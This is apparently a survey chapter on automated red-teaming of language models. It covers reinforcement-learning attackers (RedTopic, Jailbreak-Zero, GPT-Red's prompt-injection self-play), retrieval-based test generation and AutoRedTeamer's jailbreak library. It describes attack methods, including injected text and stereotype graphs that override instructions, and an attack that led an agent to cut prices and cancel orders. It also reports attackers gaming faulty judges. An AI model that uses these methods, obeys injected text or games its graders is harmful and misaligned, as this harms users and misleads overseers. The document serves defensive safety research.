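A novelty term lowers the reward by 0.5 times the share of earlier prompts identical to the new one. If every earlier prompt was A, another A earns only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, while C earns 0.4. All three prompts earn about 0.33 when A, B and C make up about 53%, 33% and 13% of the prompts. The ASR is then 54%, six points lower than with A alone, but the attacker keeps testing all three weaknesses.

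Hong and colleagues considered two simpler remedies. A larger β makes the prompts more varied, but it also keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at red teaming. An entropy bonus alone keeps the attacker random, but it doesn't take earlier prompts into account, so the attacker can keep choosing at random among a few old ones. The novelty rewards compare each prompt with all earlier prompts, one by counting shared word sequences and another by comparing embeddings.

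The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the attacker. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the novelty rewards produced more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and these drew toxic replies about as often. Against models that follow instructions, the novelty rewards made the prompts both more varied and more successful. Searching more widely evidently led the attacker to better prompts. These targets are now obsolete, but later systems still use the same kind of reward.

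### Rewarding new topics

Prompts can differ in wording and sentence meaning while staying on one subject. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found this in *RedTopic* when they trained earlier methods against GPT-4o. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly produced prompts about hackers. CALM, a later method that also rewards exploration, repeatedly produced prompts about assassins.

RedTopic's attacker, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, starts from an ordinary piece of text, by default a snippet from the discussion site Reddit. It has to write a prompt that places a harmful intent in that setting. The reward combines several aims:

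- Toxicity is a score from GPT-4o-mini for how far the target's reply supports harm.
- Topic diversity is the distance between the new prompt and reply and the most similar earlier ones. It uses embeddings from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which reflect the kind of harm more than the wording.
- Consistency is the similarity between the target's reply and the original snippet. It discourages the attacker from ignoring the setting.

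If these scores were simply averaged, the attacker could score well by meeting only the easiest aim. RedTopic therefore uses the harmonic mean, which for two scores a and b is 2ab/(a + b). Two scores of 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.5, but scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which have the same average, have a harmonic mean of only 0.18. RedTopic combines toxicity with topic diversity in this way, then combines the result with consistency. It reduces the total if the wording is too repetitive. Readable text and closeness to the original model earn separate rewards, and the training algorithm rescales each reward so that an easy one does not dominate.

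The table shows results on GPT-4o, with 10,240 attempts per method. The topic score is the total topic diversity of the successful prompts divided by the number of all attempts, so it rises when more prompts succeed and when their topics are more varied.

| Method | ASR (%) | Topic diversity (×100) | Topic score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.7 | 2.09 | 0.79 |
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 82.4 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
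| DiveR-CT | 79.9 | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| CALM | 82.7 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| RedTopic | 23.6 | 13.89 | 3.23 |

Curiosity-driven training had more than twice the attack success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning, but half the topic diversity. RedTopic succeeded less than a third as often as CALM, but covered a far wider range of topics. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the differences between methods matter more here than the absolute figures.

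RedTopic has an advantage in this comparison because its training rewards the quantity that the topic score measures. When Ding and colleagues added the same topic reward to CALM, CALM's topic score rose from 0.88 to 1.88 and its ASR fell to 51.8%. The reward alone closes over two-fifths of CALM's topic-score gap with RedTopic. RedTopic also did better on an independent measure, as its successes were spread more evenly over a standard list of harm categories than those of the other trained attackers.

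Replacing the ordinary settings with bare topic names doubled topic diversity but lowered the ASR to 6.7%. Removing the consistency reward raised the ASR to 61.8% but reduced topic diversity to 2.8, close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. The type of text also matters. Snippets of BBC news worked nearly as well as the default Reddit posts, with an ASR of 20.7%, but questions from Reddit lowered it to 7.9%.

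### Training for goals stated in plain language

RedTopic's attacker chooses its own subjects, so it is little help to a developer who wants to test for one particular failure. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026) trained an attacker at NVIDIA that takes its goal as a sentence in plain language. They also wanted it to handle goals that had no specialised judge during training.

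A large language model first expanded each goal. It wrote specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise such a request, and five yes/no questions for the judge, worded so that "yes" meant the target had failed. The program combined the examples and disguises into 36,220 instructions for training the attacker, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one and −0.2 for output in which the program could not find a prompt.

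The researchers tried two judges in training: a standard copy of Qwen3-8B, and the target itself, which graded its own replies against the five questions. Using the target as the judge generally produced a better attacker.

The training goals mostly concerned offensive language, such as insults, threats and slurs. The out-of-domain test used 29,400 inputs for goals that were not in training, including eliciting malicious code and references to nonexistent software packages. It judged replies with the detectors in garak, an open-source testing tool. These detectors were not used in this training, and most are programs that search replies for fixed patterns.

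| Test | Untrained Qwen3-8B, ASR (%) | Trained attacker, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training | 33.9 | 85.0 |
| New goals | 20.9 | 29.4 |

The gain shrinks from 51 points to 8.5. Because the goals and the judges both changed, the drop does not measure how much of the skill carried over. Some new goals had an attack success rate of zero for every attacker, because the expansion step had changed the goal so much that the prompts no longer targeted what the detector was meant to detect.

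The trained attacker also seems to have specialised too much in its training goals. Padmakumar and colleagues selected this version for its results on those goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% success on the new goals. For some new goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then fell.

Successful prompts from the best trained attackers were slightly less varied than those from the untrained model. Adding a reward for differing from the untrained model's prompts increased both variety and success on new goals in one configuration. But with the settings that had worked best before, the same reward made training collapse, and the attacker almost never succeeded. The researchers did not find out why, so a diversity reward is not a safe default.

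### Trading success against variety and realism

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) controls the trade-off through the training data instead of the reward. The attacker, Gemma 3 27B, receives only the description of a forbidden category, such as fraud or election misinformation, and writes thousands of prompts for it. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each prompt five times, and the prompt counts as successful only if Llama Guard 3 classifies all five answers as unsafe.

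The program then pairs successful prompts with ones that drew at most three unsafe answers. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model more likely to write the successful prompt in each pair and less likely to write the other. The target has already answered the prompts, so it does not need to run during training.

The choice of pairs determines what the attacker learns. For variety, the researchers collect 5,000 pairs per category, find the two most similar successful prompts, delete one, and repeat until 2,000 pairs remain. For realism, which they call fidelity, they add 1,000 pairs in which both prompts succeeded but one reads more like a real user's message. Generated prompts have higher fidelity when a small language model trained on real user prompts assigns them higher probability.

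In the table, diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category. A category counts as covered if its ASR is above 10%.

| Attacker | Categories covered (of 14) | ASR (%) | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on success only | 13 | 56.2 | 182 | 0.433 |
| With pairs chosen for variety | 12 | 52.5 | 346 | 0.436 |
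| With added pairs for fidelity | 12 | 50.9 | 169 | 0.553 |
| With both | 12 | 48.4 | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on success alone raised the ASR but lowered variety and fidelity. Choosing pairs for variety nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the ASR by less than four points. The attacker trained for both qualities beat the untrained one on every measure, though its ASR was about eight points lower than with training on success alone. A developer collecting examples for safety training would want variety, while one estimating how often real users will encounter a failure would want fidelity.

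The training pairs came from only nine of the 14 categories, yet the ASR in both groups rose to between two and four times its former level. With more than about 3,000 pairs per category, results on the unseen categories got worse, much as they did with extra training in NVIDIA's experiment.

Hu and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer acts on the results. They trained the target to refuse the successful prompts, retrained the attacker on fresh data from the improved target, and repeated the cycle.

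| Times the target was retrained | Untrained attacker, ASR (%) | Trained attacker, ASR (%) | Trained attacker, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1 | 48.4 | 321 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 42.1 | 302 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 39.4 | 306 |

Two rounds of repair cut the untrained attacker's ASR by about a third but the retrained attacker's by less than a fifth, so much of the target's apparent improvement disappears when the attacker can adapt. The diversity figures suggest that the attacker did not keep its success by concentrating on a few topics. The table does not show how many harmless requests the repaired target refused, so some of the improvement could come from excessive refusal.

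Ding and colleagues tried a similar repair on a small GPT-2 model. A third of its new training examples paired RedTopic's prompts with refusals, and the rest were ordinary instructions meant to preserve its general abilities. On two outside sets of hostile prompts, the repaired model refused 25% more often on average than one repaired with DiveR-CT's prompts. This supports the case for topic diversity, but GPT-2 is old and weak, so the result may not hold for current models.

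### Training attacker and defenders together

OpenAI merged these alternating steps into one process, called self-play. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it alongside several target models, which they call defenders. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. It dealt mainly with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a web page, file or message to override a model's instructions. A smaller part of the training dealt with requests for forbidden content.

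Each round begins with an ordinary task for a defender, a goal for the attacker, and one place where the attacker may insert text. The attacker can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. Programs and language models check that the submission respects the limits, and an invalid one earns 0. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal. The defender earns one only if it resists the attack and finishes its task, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

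In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths led it to exploit the particular weaknesses of each. When the researchers checked this with nine defenders with fixed weights, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had not settled on one universal method. Because the variety comes from the targets, this approach doesn't need a formula that measures how much prompts differ.

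GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so comparing the two gives a fair idea of what the training added. In one test, both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did better when it could try out drafts. GPT-Red had the highest attack success rate. In another test, both tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They progressed about equally on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

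OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a rerun of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attack success rate against this model was below 4%. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one hard class of attacks, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that humans had written for the competition, once the researchers had corrected one grading error. It did worse on types of attack and scenario deliberately left out of its training, resisting from just over 50% to 89% of attacks.

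GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of GPT-Red. A smaller controlled experiment is more informative. The researchers trained the same kind of defender against fixed-weight attackers, with and without the ability to try drafts, and against an attacker that kept learning. Training against the learning attacker produced the defender that was most robust on new tests. The 4% figure may also make GPT-5.6 look more robust than it is, because it comes from the attacker whose prompts trained the model. In Jailbreak-Zero's rounds, an attacker retrained on the repaired target regained much of the success it had lost.

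### New failures, or mistakes by the judge?

Like AutoRISE's coding agent, a trained attacker can learn to satisfy a faulty judge instead of making the target fail. Padmakumar and colleagues saw this in a pilot study where the judge was a single detector meant to recognise malicious software. The detector only checked whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to earn the reward by vaguely asking for a script. When the researchers trained on many goals and gave the judge written questions, they no longer found significant examples of this.

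The same problem occurred in GPT-Red's training. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The checking program recorded a violation, although a person would probably say the rule was about emojis and similar symbols. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous cases.

The bank's system closes one of these loopholes. In one test, the attacker must hide a given piece of personal information from a detector. If the attacker leaves the information out, the detector finds nothing and the attack appears to have worked. The program therefore checks that the information is present and gives no reward if it is missing.

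A judge's mistake does not prove that the attacker has learned to exploit it. Liu and colleagues collected 274 attacks that their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted as successes even though its written explanations suggested that the target had done something other than the selected goal. One of the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that none had achieved the goal, and a second automated judge rejected 223 of them. Because the team picked suspicious cases, the numbers do not measure how common such errors are. A rising share of false successes during training would be evidence of exploitation, and a tester could measure it by having people review samples from early and late rounds.

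Another safeguard is to use different judges for training and testing. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains an attacker to hold whole conversations, used a separate judge for its final results and found that human ratings largely agreed with the automated scores. RedTopic's final results depend on a vote among five judges, one of which also supplied the training reward. Jailbreak-Zero's table is weaker evidence in this respect because Llama Guard 3 both selected the training pairs and judged the results. Separate judges help only if they make different mistakes, and two language models may well make some of the same ones.

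An attack's success is most convincing when confirming it takes no judgement. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. Anyone could confirm this by looking at the prices and orders. Tests of chat models are seldom this easy to check, because someone must decide whether a reply is harmful.

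## How are test prompts generated from retrieved documents?

A trained attacker model writes mostly from what it learned in training. Retrieval also gives it documents to draw on. These can supply the subject of a test, such as a false story that fact-checkers have recorded. They can supply text that the program places in the target's input to see whether the target repeats it. They can also supply a testing method, when the program reads research on attacks and turns it into code.

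These uses change different parts of the test, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A fact-check supplies the content of a prompt, and the request around that content can stay plain. A research paper supplies a technique that works on any subject.

### From fact-checks to test prompts

False stories differ from country to country, so prompts translated from English miss much of what circulates elsewhere. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) instead took their prompt topics from professional fact-checkers. They collected 9,815 fact-checks published between January 2022 and December 2024, excluding claims the fact-checkers had found true. About a third came from US outlets, in English (2,633) and Spanish (646). The rest came from Indian outlets, in English (3,337) and Hindi (3,199).

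A fact-check usually covers one claim, but disinformation campaigns tend to repeat a few larger stories in many versions, so the researchers grouped the claims into narratives. They turned each claim into an embedding, compressed it to five numbers, and clustered the results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points, leaves out isolated ones, and does not need the number of groups in advance. They did this separately for each pair of language and country and found 501 clusters: 109 for the US in English, 78 for the US in Spanish, 165 for India in English and 149 for India in Hindi.

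Next, GPT-4o turned each cluster into a knowledge graph, in which each statement is a triplet of a start node, a relationship and an end node. The nodes are things such as people, places and organisations, and statements that share a node are connected through it. In one cluster of 20 claims, the COVID-19 vaccine became a central node linked to each celebrity it was rumoured to have killed.

Building the graph also removes the fact-checkers' corrections. One example in the instructions to GPT-4o is a fact-check stating that the US government had not dismissed the health official Anthony Fauci. The matching triplet links Fauci to the government by a dismissal, as in the rumour. An attacker model that read the original sentence might ask the target to write the corrected version, which would not test the target.

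Finally, the attacker model, again GPT-4o, wrote a test prompt from each graph. It had to pick at most two details, combine them into one believable story, and instruct a chat model to write a tweet presenting the story as real. The prompt had to be in the language of the original claims. These prompts test for harmful compliance, so a target model that writes the tweet fails whether or not it has the facts.

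### Single claims, clusters and graphs

Cuevas and colleagues compared three versions of the attacker to find out what each step contributed. One received a single randomly chosen claim, another received all the claims in a cluster, and the third received the knowledge graph. The targets were four models from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) across the four pairs of language and country.

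| Target | Single claim, ASR (%) | Clustered claims, ASR (%) | Knowledge graph, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 86.1 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0 | 90.9 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.0 | 70.3 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 26.7 | 30.6 |

On average across the four targets, clustering added 8.4 percentage points and the graph added another 5.5. But the single claims came from the whole collection, including one-off rumours that the clustering left out, so the single-claim and clustered versions differ in their subjects as well as in how much material the attacker saw. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, failing most often on single claims.

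The benefit of the graph was also uneven. Against GPT-4o, the graph raised the ASR for India from 81.2% to 88.0% in English and from 84.6% to 94.5% in Hindi, but the ASR for the US fell slightly in both languages. Cuevas and colleagues value the graphs mainly because people can read them. A developer can see which names and places a narrative involves and prepare the model for questions about them, for example before an election.

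Some of these rates are probably higher than the first drafts alone would have given. A GPT-4o judge scored every attack from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the program regenerated any attack that scored below 4. One of the researchers then reviewed the attacks by hand. The filter is useful because a target that complies with an innocent request has not failed. It also selects prompts for which the judge is likely to count compliance as a violation, and the same judge later scored the replies. Attacks that never passed the filter stayed in the total as failures, so removing them did not raise the ASR. But, as with Rainbow Teaming's grid, the rates leave out the discarded drafts.

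A second problem is that GPT-4o both writes the attacks and is a target of them. Any story it agrees to write has already passed its safety training once, so it may be more likely to comply when it receives that story as a target. To check this, the researchers regenerated the attacks with Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o's average ASR fell to 75.8%, almost entirely because of Hindi, where it dropped from 94.5% to 40.9%. In the other three pairs it stayed between 85.9% and 89.2%, close to the original figures.

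The Hindi ASR fell by more than half for all four targets, which suggests that Llama 3.1 70B wrote poor Hindi attacks, not that GPT-4o was unusually vulnerable to its own. Llama was also no more vulnerable to attacks it had written itself. GPT-4o's double role as attack writer and target therefore seems to explain little of the high ASR in English and Spanish. It may still have affected the Hindi results, because the Hindi test changed the quality of the attacks as well as their author.

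Two coders for each country also checked the GPT-4o judge by rereading a balanced sample of 200 replies. Agreement among the two coders and the judge, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.962 for the US and 0.650 for India, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was lower for India because one coder was strict, while the other agreed with the judge on every reply. The judge was therefore a reasonable substitute for most of the coders, although all of them belonged to the research team and worked from the same examples.

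The form of the request mattered as much as the retrieved story. Asking for a news headline instead of a tweet raised Llama 3.1 8B's ASR from 39.3% to 71.7% in Hindi but lowered it from 29.4% to 7.3% in US English. A tester who asked only for tweets would have missed this large gap between languages. GPT-4o's average ASR fell from 89.6% to 76.0% when the prompt no longer included the instruction to frame the story controversially. The provocative wording therefore did not cause the refusals, and some of it evidently helped the attacks.

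The target models most often refused stories about public health, especially COVID-19. For the US, they also refused some stories about wars and some potentially defamatory claims about public figures. For India, they mostly refused stories about religious conflict and prominent politicians. A single average doesn't show that the models can have different weaknesses for two countries with similar success rates.

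### Incident reports and encyclopaedia articles

Fact-checks are a natural source for tests of disinformation, but they hold little about fraud or invasions of privacy. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) draws on the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of reports about incidents and controversies involving AI. Its program generates new benchmarks on demand instead of reusing a fixed list.

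For each category of harm, the program retrieves incident reports and examples from existing sets of red-teaming prompts. A language model then writes new, short requests on related subjects. In the published example, the category is impersonation, the reports describe voice-cloning scams, and the model must write eight prompts. The program checks that each prompt fits the category, should be refused by a safe model, and is of reasonable quality. Three small models answer the prompts that pass, and the program uses the results to make the next round neither too easy nor too hard.

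After eight rounds, the program had 4,656 candidate prompts. It chose 1,768 of them for difficulty, variety, distance from older benchmarks and, above all, how well they separated models. A prompt's separability is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that handle it safely. A prompt that half the models handle safely scores 0.25, the maximum, while one that every model refuses scores 0. Of the chosen prompts, 830 came directly from the generation step, and 938 were mutations, which change the surface of a prompt but keep its harmful aim.

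Across 24 models, the share of safe replies ranged from 51.7% to 99.4%, corresponding to ASRs of 48.3% to 0.6%. For seven of the models, the table compares these results with those on aiXamine, an earlier collection of fixed tests. Its last two columns come from a separate comparison between the main judge and Llama Guard 4.

| Target | aiXamine, safe (%) | SSP-Bench, main results, safe (%) | Judge comparison, main judge, safe (%) | Judge comparison, Llama Guard 4, safe (%) |
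|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.6 | 99.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.9 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 99.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 85.5 | 13.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1 | 55.5 | 52.4 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8 | 51.7 | 26.3 | 86.3 |

The main results suggest that fixed tests hide large differences between models, which is probably true. But Deniz and colleagues chose the prompts partly because they divided models, so some of the wide range comes from that selection. The safe rates in the judge comparison are a more serious problem. The second and third columns of figures should describe the same benchmark and judge, yet Gemma 3 27B falls from 85.5% to 13.5%, and the published account does not explain why. Llama Guard 4 is also far more lenient than the main judge, partly because its policy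 has no category for some of the harms in the test. The absolute rates therefore need caution. The two judges agree well on which models are safer, but Gemma's position changes greatly between the two sets of results.

The researchers asked two people to label 200 of the prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline. The two agreed on 93.5% of them, and most of the 13 disagreements involved the borderline label. This shows only that people mostly agree on which requests a model should refuse, so it is stronger evidence about the prompts than about the replies.

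The new rankings also exposed a problem in aiXamine. Deniz and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of −0.016 between the overall safety rankings on aiXamine and SSP-Bench. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The aiXamine average combines seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language, and models that did well on the first kind often did badly on the second. With the seven refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.670, so the new prompts and the old refusal tests do measure something similar.

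Across the panel, models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones as well. Qwen 3.5 models, for example, gave safe replies to 98–99% of the harmful prompts but substantive answers to only 78–84% of a separate set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

For factual questions, SSP-Bench retrieves Wikipedia passages instead of incident reports. A language model writes a question whose answer appears in the passage, and the program checks the answer against the passage. The judge can then use the passage to grade replies. An incident report can't be used this way in a safety test because it shows that a type of harm has occurred, but not whether a particular reply would help someone cause it.

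GPT-5 mini avoided a wrong answer on 92.9% of 1,281 factual questions and Gemma 3 1B on 46.4%, if refusals count as acceptable. Models gave wrong answers to 31.7% of the questions about quantities and statistics, but to under 9% of those about years, decades or historical periods. A tester could use the same passages to test whether models correct falsehoods, by writing a false version of a documented fact into the question and keeping the passage as the answer key.

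### Placing retrieved text in the target's input

In both of these systems, the attacker reads the retrieved documents and the target sees only the finished prompt. *Red-Teaming for Uncovering Societal Bias in Large Language Models* (Luo, Ghawanmeh et al., 2025) describes BiasKG, a method that shows the retrieved material to the target. BiasKG searches a graph of social stereotypes for statements related to a question, then tells the target to treat these statements as a superior source of knowledge.

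The stereotypes came from an existing dataset, the Social Bias Inference Corpus. GPT-4 converted 25,602 entries into 51,371 triplets connecting 13,348 nodes. Each triplet should start with a social group and link it to a stereotype or to a broader group. The links to broader groups matter because many stereotypes concern combinations of traits. For example, the node for immigrant women has "belong to" links to the "immigrants" and "women" nodes.

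When a question comes in, the program searches the graph in two steps, which the researchers call two-hop retrieval:

1. It turns the question and all the nodes into embeddings and keeps the k nodes most similar to the question.
2. It follows the links from those nodes to further nodes and keeps the k most similar to the question.

It then collects every triplet that touches a node from either step, ranks these triplets by similarity to the question, and places the top k in the target's input. For a question about an immigrant woman, the first step might find the node for immigrant women, and the second would add the nodes for immigrants and for women. The ranking can therefore include stereotypes about the broader groups, which an ordinary search for the closest node would miss.

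Luo and colleagues tested this on six models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. In one test, the target had to agree or disagree with 1,154 stereotyped statements, and any agreement counted as a biased answer. The table gives the rate of agreement when the researchers asked for an explanation, then the rate when they did not. The plain instruction asked the target for a harmful answer without ethical warnings and used no retrieved text.

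| Target | No attack (%) | Plain instruction (%) | BiasKG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.4 / 0.4 | 22.6 / 28.0 | 0.9 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 / 0.9 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 27.9 / 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.4 / 1.4 | 2.5 / 1.6 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 43.2 / 27.8 | 12.9 / 41.1 | 44.3 / 33.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.4 / 0.9 | 7.9 / 22.4 | 44.6 / 35.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.8 / 21.9 | 68.1 / 65.7 | 70.4 / 72.8 |

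The effects vary greatly between models. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.4% to 27.9% when it had to explain its answer, but fell from 0.9% to 0.0% when it didn't. The researchers repeated the GPT-4o test with more randomness in its answers and got nearly the same result. Having to justify an answer may have led the model to build a case from the statements it was given. But the two Llama models were strongly affected whether or not they had to explain their answers, and Mistral 7B hardly changed.

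On Llama 3 70B, retrieval did only slightly better than the plain instruction, while on GPT-3.5 Turbo it did much worse. BiasKG adds both the stereotypes and an instruction to trust them, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Luo and colleagues did not test unrelated statements under the same instruction, which would show how much the retrieved content matters. Even the "no attack" runs used a standing instruction to answer from the supplied context and never refuse, so they do not show how the models behave in ordinary use.

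A second test used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about short scenes, each with three possible answers, one of them unbiased. When Llama 3 70B had to explain its answers, BiasKG raised its share of biased answers from 9.8% to 17.9%, counting only the questions it answered. But the model refused 42.7% of questions with BiasKG and 0.9% without it, so biased answers rose only from about 9.7% to 10.3% of all attempts.

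BiasKG was generally more effective on the stereotyped statements, and Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because the graph matched them better. The top three triplets shared at least one word with 81.0% of the statements, compared with 65.7% of the BBQ questions. This measure is crude because a single shared word counts as a match, but the explanation is plausible. The method tests whether a target model resists biased text that someone has supplied. A model that retrieves its own documents from the web faces a related risk, although it usually hasn't been instructed to prioritize them over what it learned in training.

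### Retrieving new testing methods

Attack research moves quickly, so a tester who relies on last year's techniques may miss newer weaknesses. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for new research and adds the attack methods it finds to a library. One agent builds the library and another uses it.

The first agent, the strategy proposer, starts with the papers behind the attacks already in the library. It searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search service, for related papers from the past year and scores each for novelty, difference from the existing attacks, and reported success. It uses the best papers to propose methods that work without access to the target's weights, and also combines ideas from several papers into new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes each method as a Python program, which the system tries on part of HarmBench. If the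 attack success rate is below 30%, the agent revises the code before adding it to the library.

The second agent runs the tests. It can start from a specific request or from only the name of a risk, which it breaks down into concrete scenarios. It chooses an attack from the library, uses it to rewrite the prompt, and tries the result on the target. Besides the judge, a separate check catches prompts that have drifted from the original subject. If an attempt fails, the agent can apply another attack on top of the first.

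A memory guides the choice of attack, and it has three parts:

- Long-term memory stores earlier test cases and the attacks used on them.
- A table of statistics records how often each attack has succeeded, how many queries it needed and how often the agent has used it.
- Short-term memory lists the attacks already tried on the current prompt.

For a new prompt, the agent uses embeddings to find similar past cases and checks which combinations worked on them. This is also retrieval, but from the system's own records instead of outside documents.

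Zhou and colleagues began with four human-designed attacks, and the proposer added eight more. They tested the system on 240 HarmBench prompts, using four models from 2023 and 2024. The table compares the system with PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo, and a single jailbreak written by an expert.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B, ASR (%) | GPT-4o, ASR (%) | Mixtral 8x7B, ASR (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
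| PAIR | 60 | 53 | 81 | 4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67 | 76 | 96 | 2 |
| Expert's jailbreak | 63 | 37 | 91 | 14 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82 | 69 | 96 | 28 |

AutoRedTeamer did best on two of the targets, tied on Mixtral and came second to AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o. Building its library took 82 calls to language models, compared with about 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo's preparation. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it doubled the success rate of the expert's jailbreak, although nearly three-quarters of the prompts still failed.

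It is less clear how much of this came from reading research. On Llama 3.1 70B, the full library reached 82%, compared with 75% for the four original attacks alone and 78% for the proposer's attacks alone. If all three runs used the full set of 240 prompts, the new attacks added about 17 successes. The gain reflects both reading and invention, because the agent devised some of the new attacks itself. One of these, which disguises requests with obscure cultural references, succeeded 48% of the time on its own, compared with 31% for a published method that rewrites requests in the past tense.

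The system's best combination joined the expert's jailbreak to ArtPrompt, a published method that hides words in pictures made of text characters. Both were in the library from the start, so the combination used none of the new attacks. When Zhou and colleagues tested this pair separately, it reached 83%, slightly more than the full system.

Memory seems to have mattered more than the additions to the library. Against GPT-4o, the ASR fell from 69% to 43% when the agent chose attacks without memory, and to 12% when it chose at random, so a system with a dozen methods evidently needs a good way to choose among them. The library comparison used a different target, so its results are not strictly comparable with these.

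The agent can also write test prompts from the names of 314 risk categories. On Llama 3 8B, these prompts had an attack success rate of 90%, compared with 21% for a benchmark of human-curated prompts for the same categories. That comparison favours AutoRedTeamer because it kept revising its prompts against the target, while the benchmark's prompts stayed fixed. Zhou and colleagues warn that adapting prompts this way may find narrow weaknesses that other models don't share.

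### What does retrieval add to a well-prompted attacker?

For example, a tester could skip the documents and ask a capable model for false stories likely to spread in India. The model's training data includes a lot about the country, so it would probably produce some convincing ones. Diao and colleagues reached high attack success rates with invented personas and no seed prompts, so an attacker does not need retrieved material to make a target model fail.

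All three versions of the attacker that Cuevas and colleagues tested worked from fact-checks, so their comparison shows how to organise retrieved claims but not whether retrieving them raises the attack success rate (ASR). Deniz and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the incident reports either. They compared the 830 directly generated prompts with the 938 mutations and found nearly the same agreement with the older refusal tests (τ of 0.732 and 0.735). But the mutations kept the harmful aims of the prompts they were made from, so neither set of prompts shows what the generator would have written without the reports.

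A fair test would give two copies of the same attacker model the same instructions and the same number of attempts. One copy would receive the fact-checks, and the other only the country, language and general topic. Testers could then compare the two copies' ASRs and count how many of the fact-checkers' recorded narratives each copy covered. The second measure matters because a well-prompted attacker without the fact-checks might succeed just as often while covering only the best-known rumours.

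Some studies have compared attackers with and without retrieval of earlier attacks. In *TRAP* (2026), an attacker chooses among 164 strategies arranged in a tree, with or without examples of past successes. Retrieval raised the attack success rate on four of the six targets where any attack worked, by up to 38.4 percentage points on GPT-4o mini. In *RedCoder* (2025), an attacker converses with models that write code and retrieves summaries of strategies from earlier attacks. Every version with retrieval did better than the version without it, and retrieving a new summary as the conversation developed worked better than reusing the first one.

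These results are good evidence that a record of successful attacks helps an attacker, as the memory did in AutoRedTeamer. They don't show that news stories or incident reports help too, because a past success contains information about what works against a target, while a fact-check supplies only a topic for the prompt.

The better argument for retrieving subjects is that tests then cover the people who appear in local narratives. Cuevas and colleagues found that the five people who appeared most often in the US narratives were entirely different from those in the Indian ones, while English and Spanish narratives within the US had many names in common. Translating American prompts into Hindi would have tested stories about the wrong people. Retrieved claims also come with a published source and a date, which help a judge check the facts and a developer trace a failure back to a real rumour.

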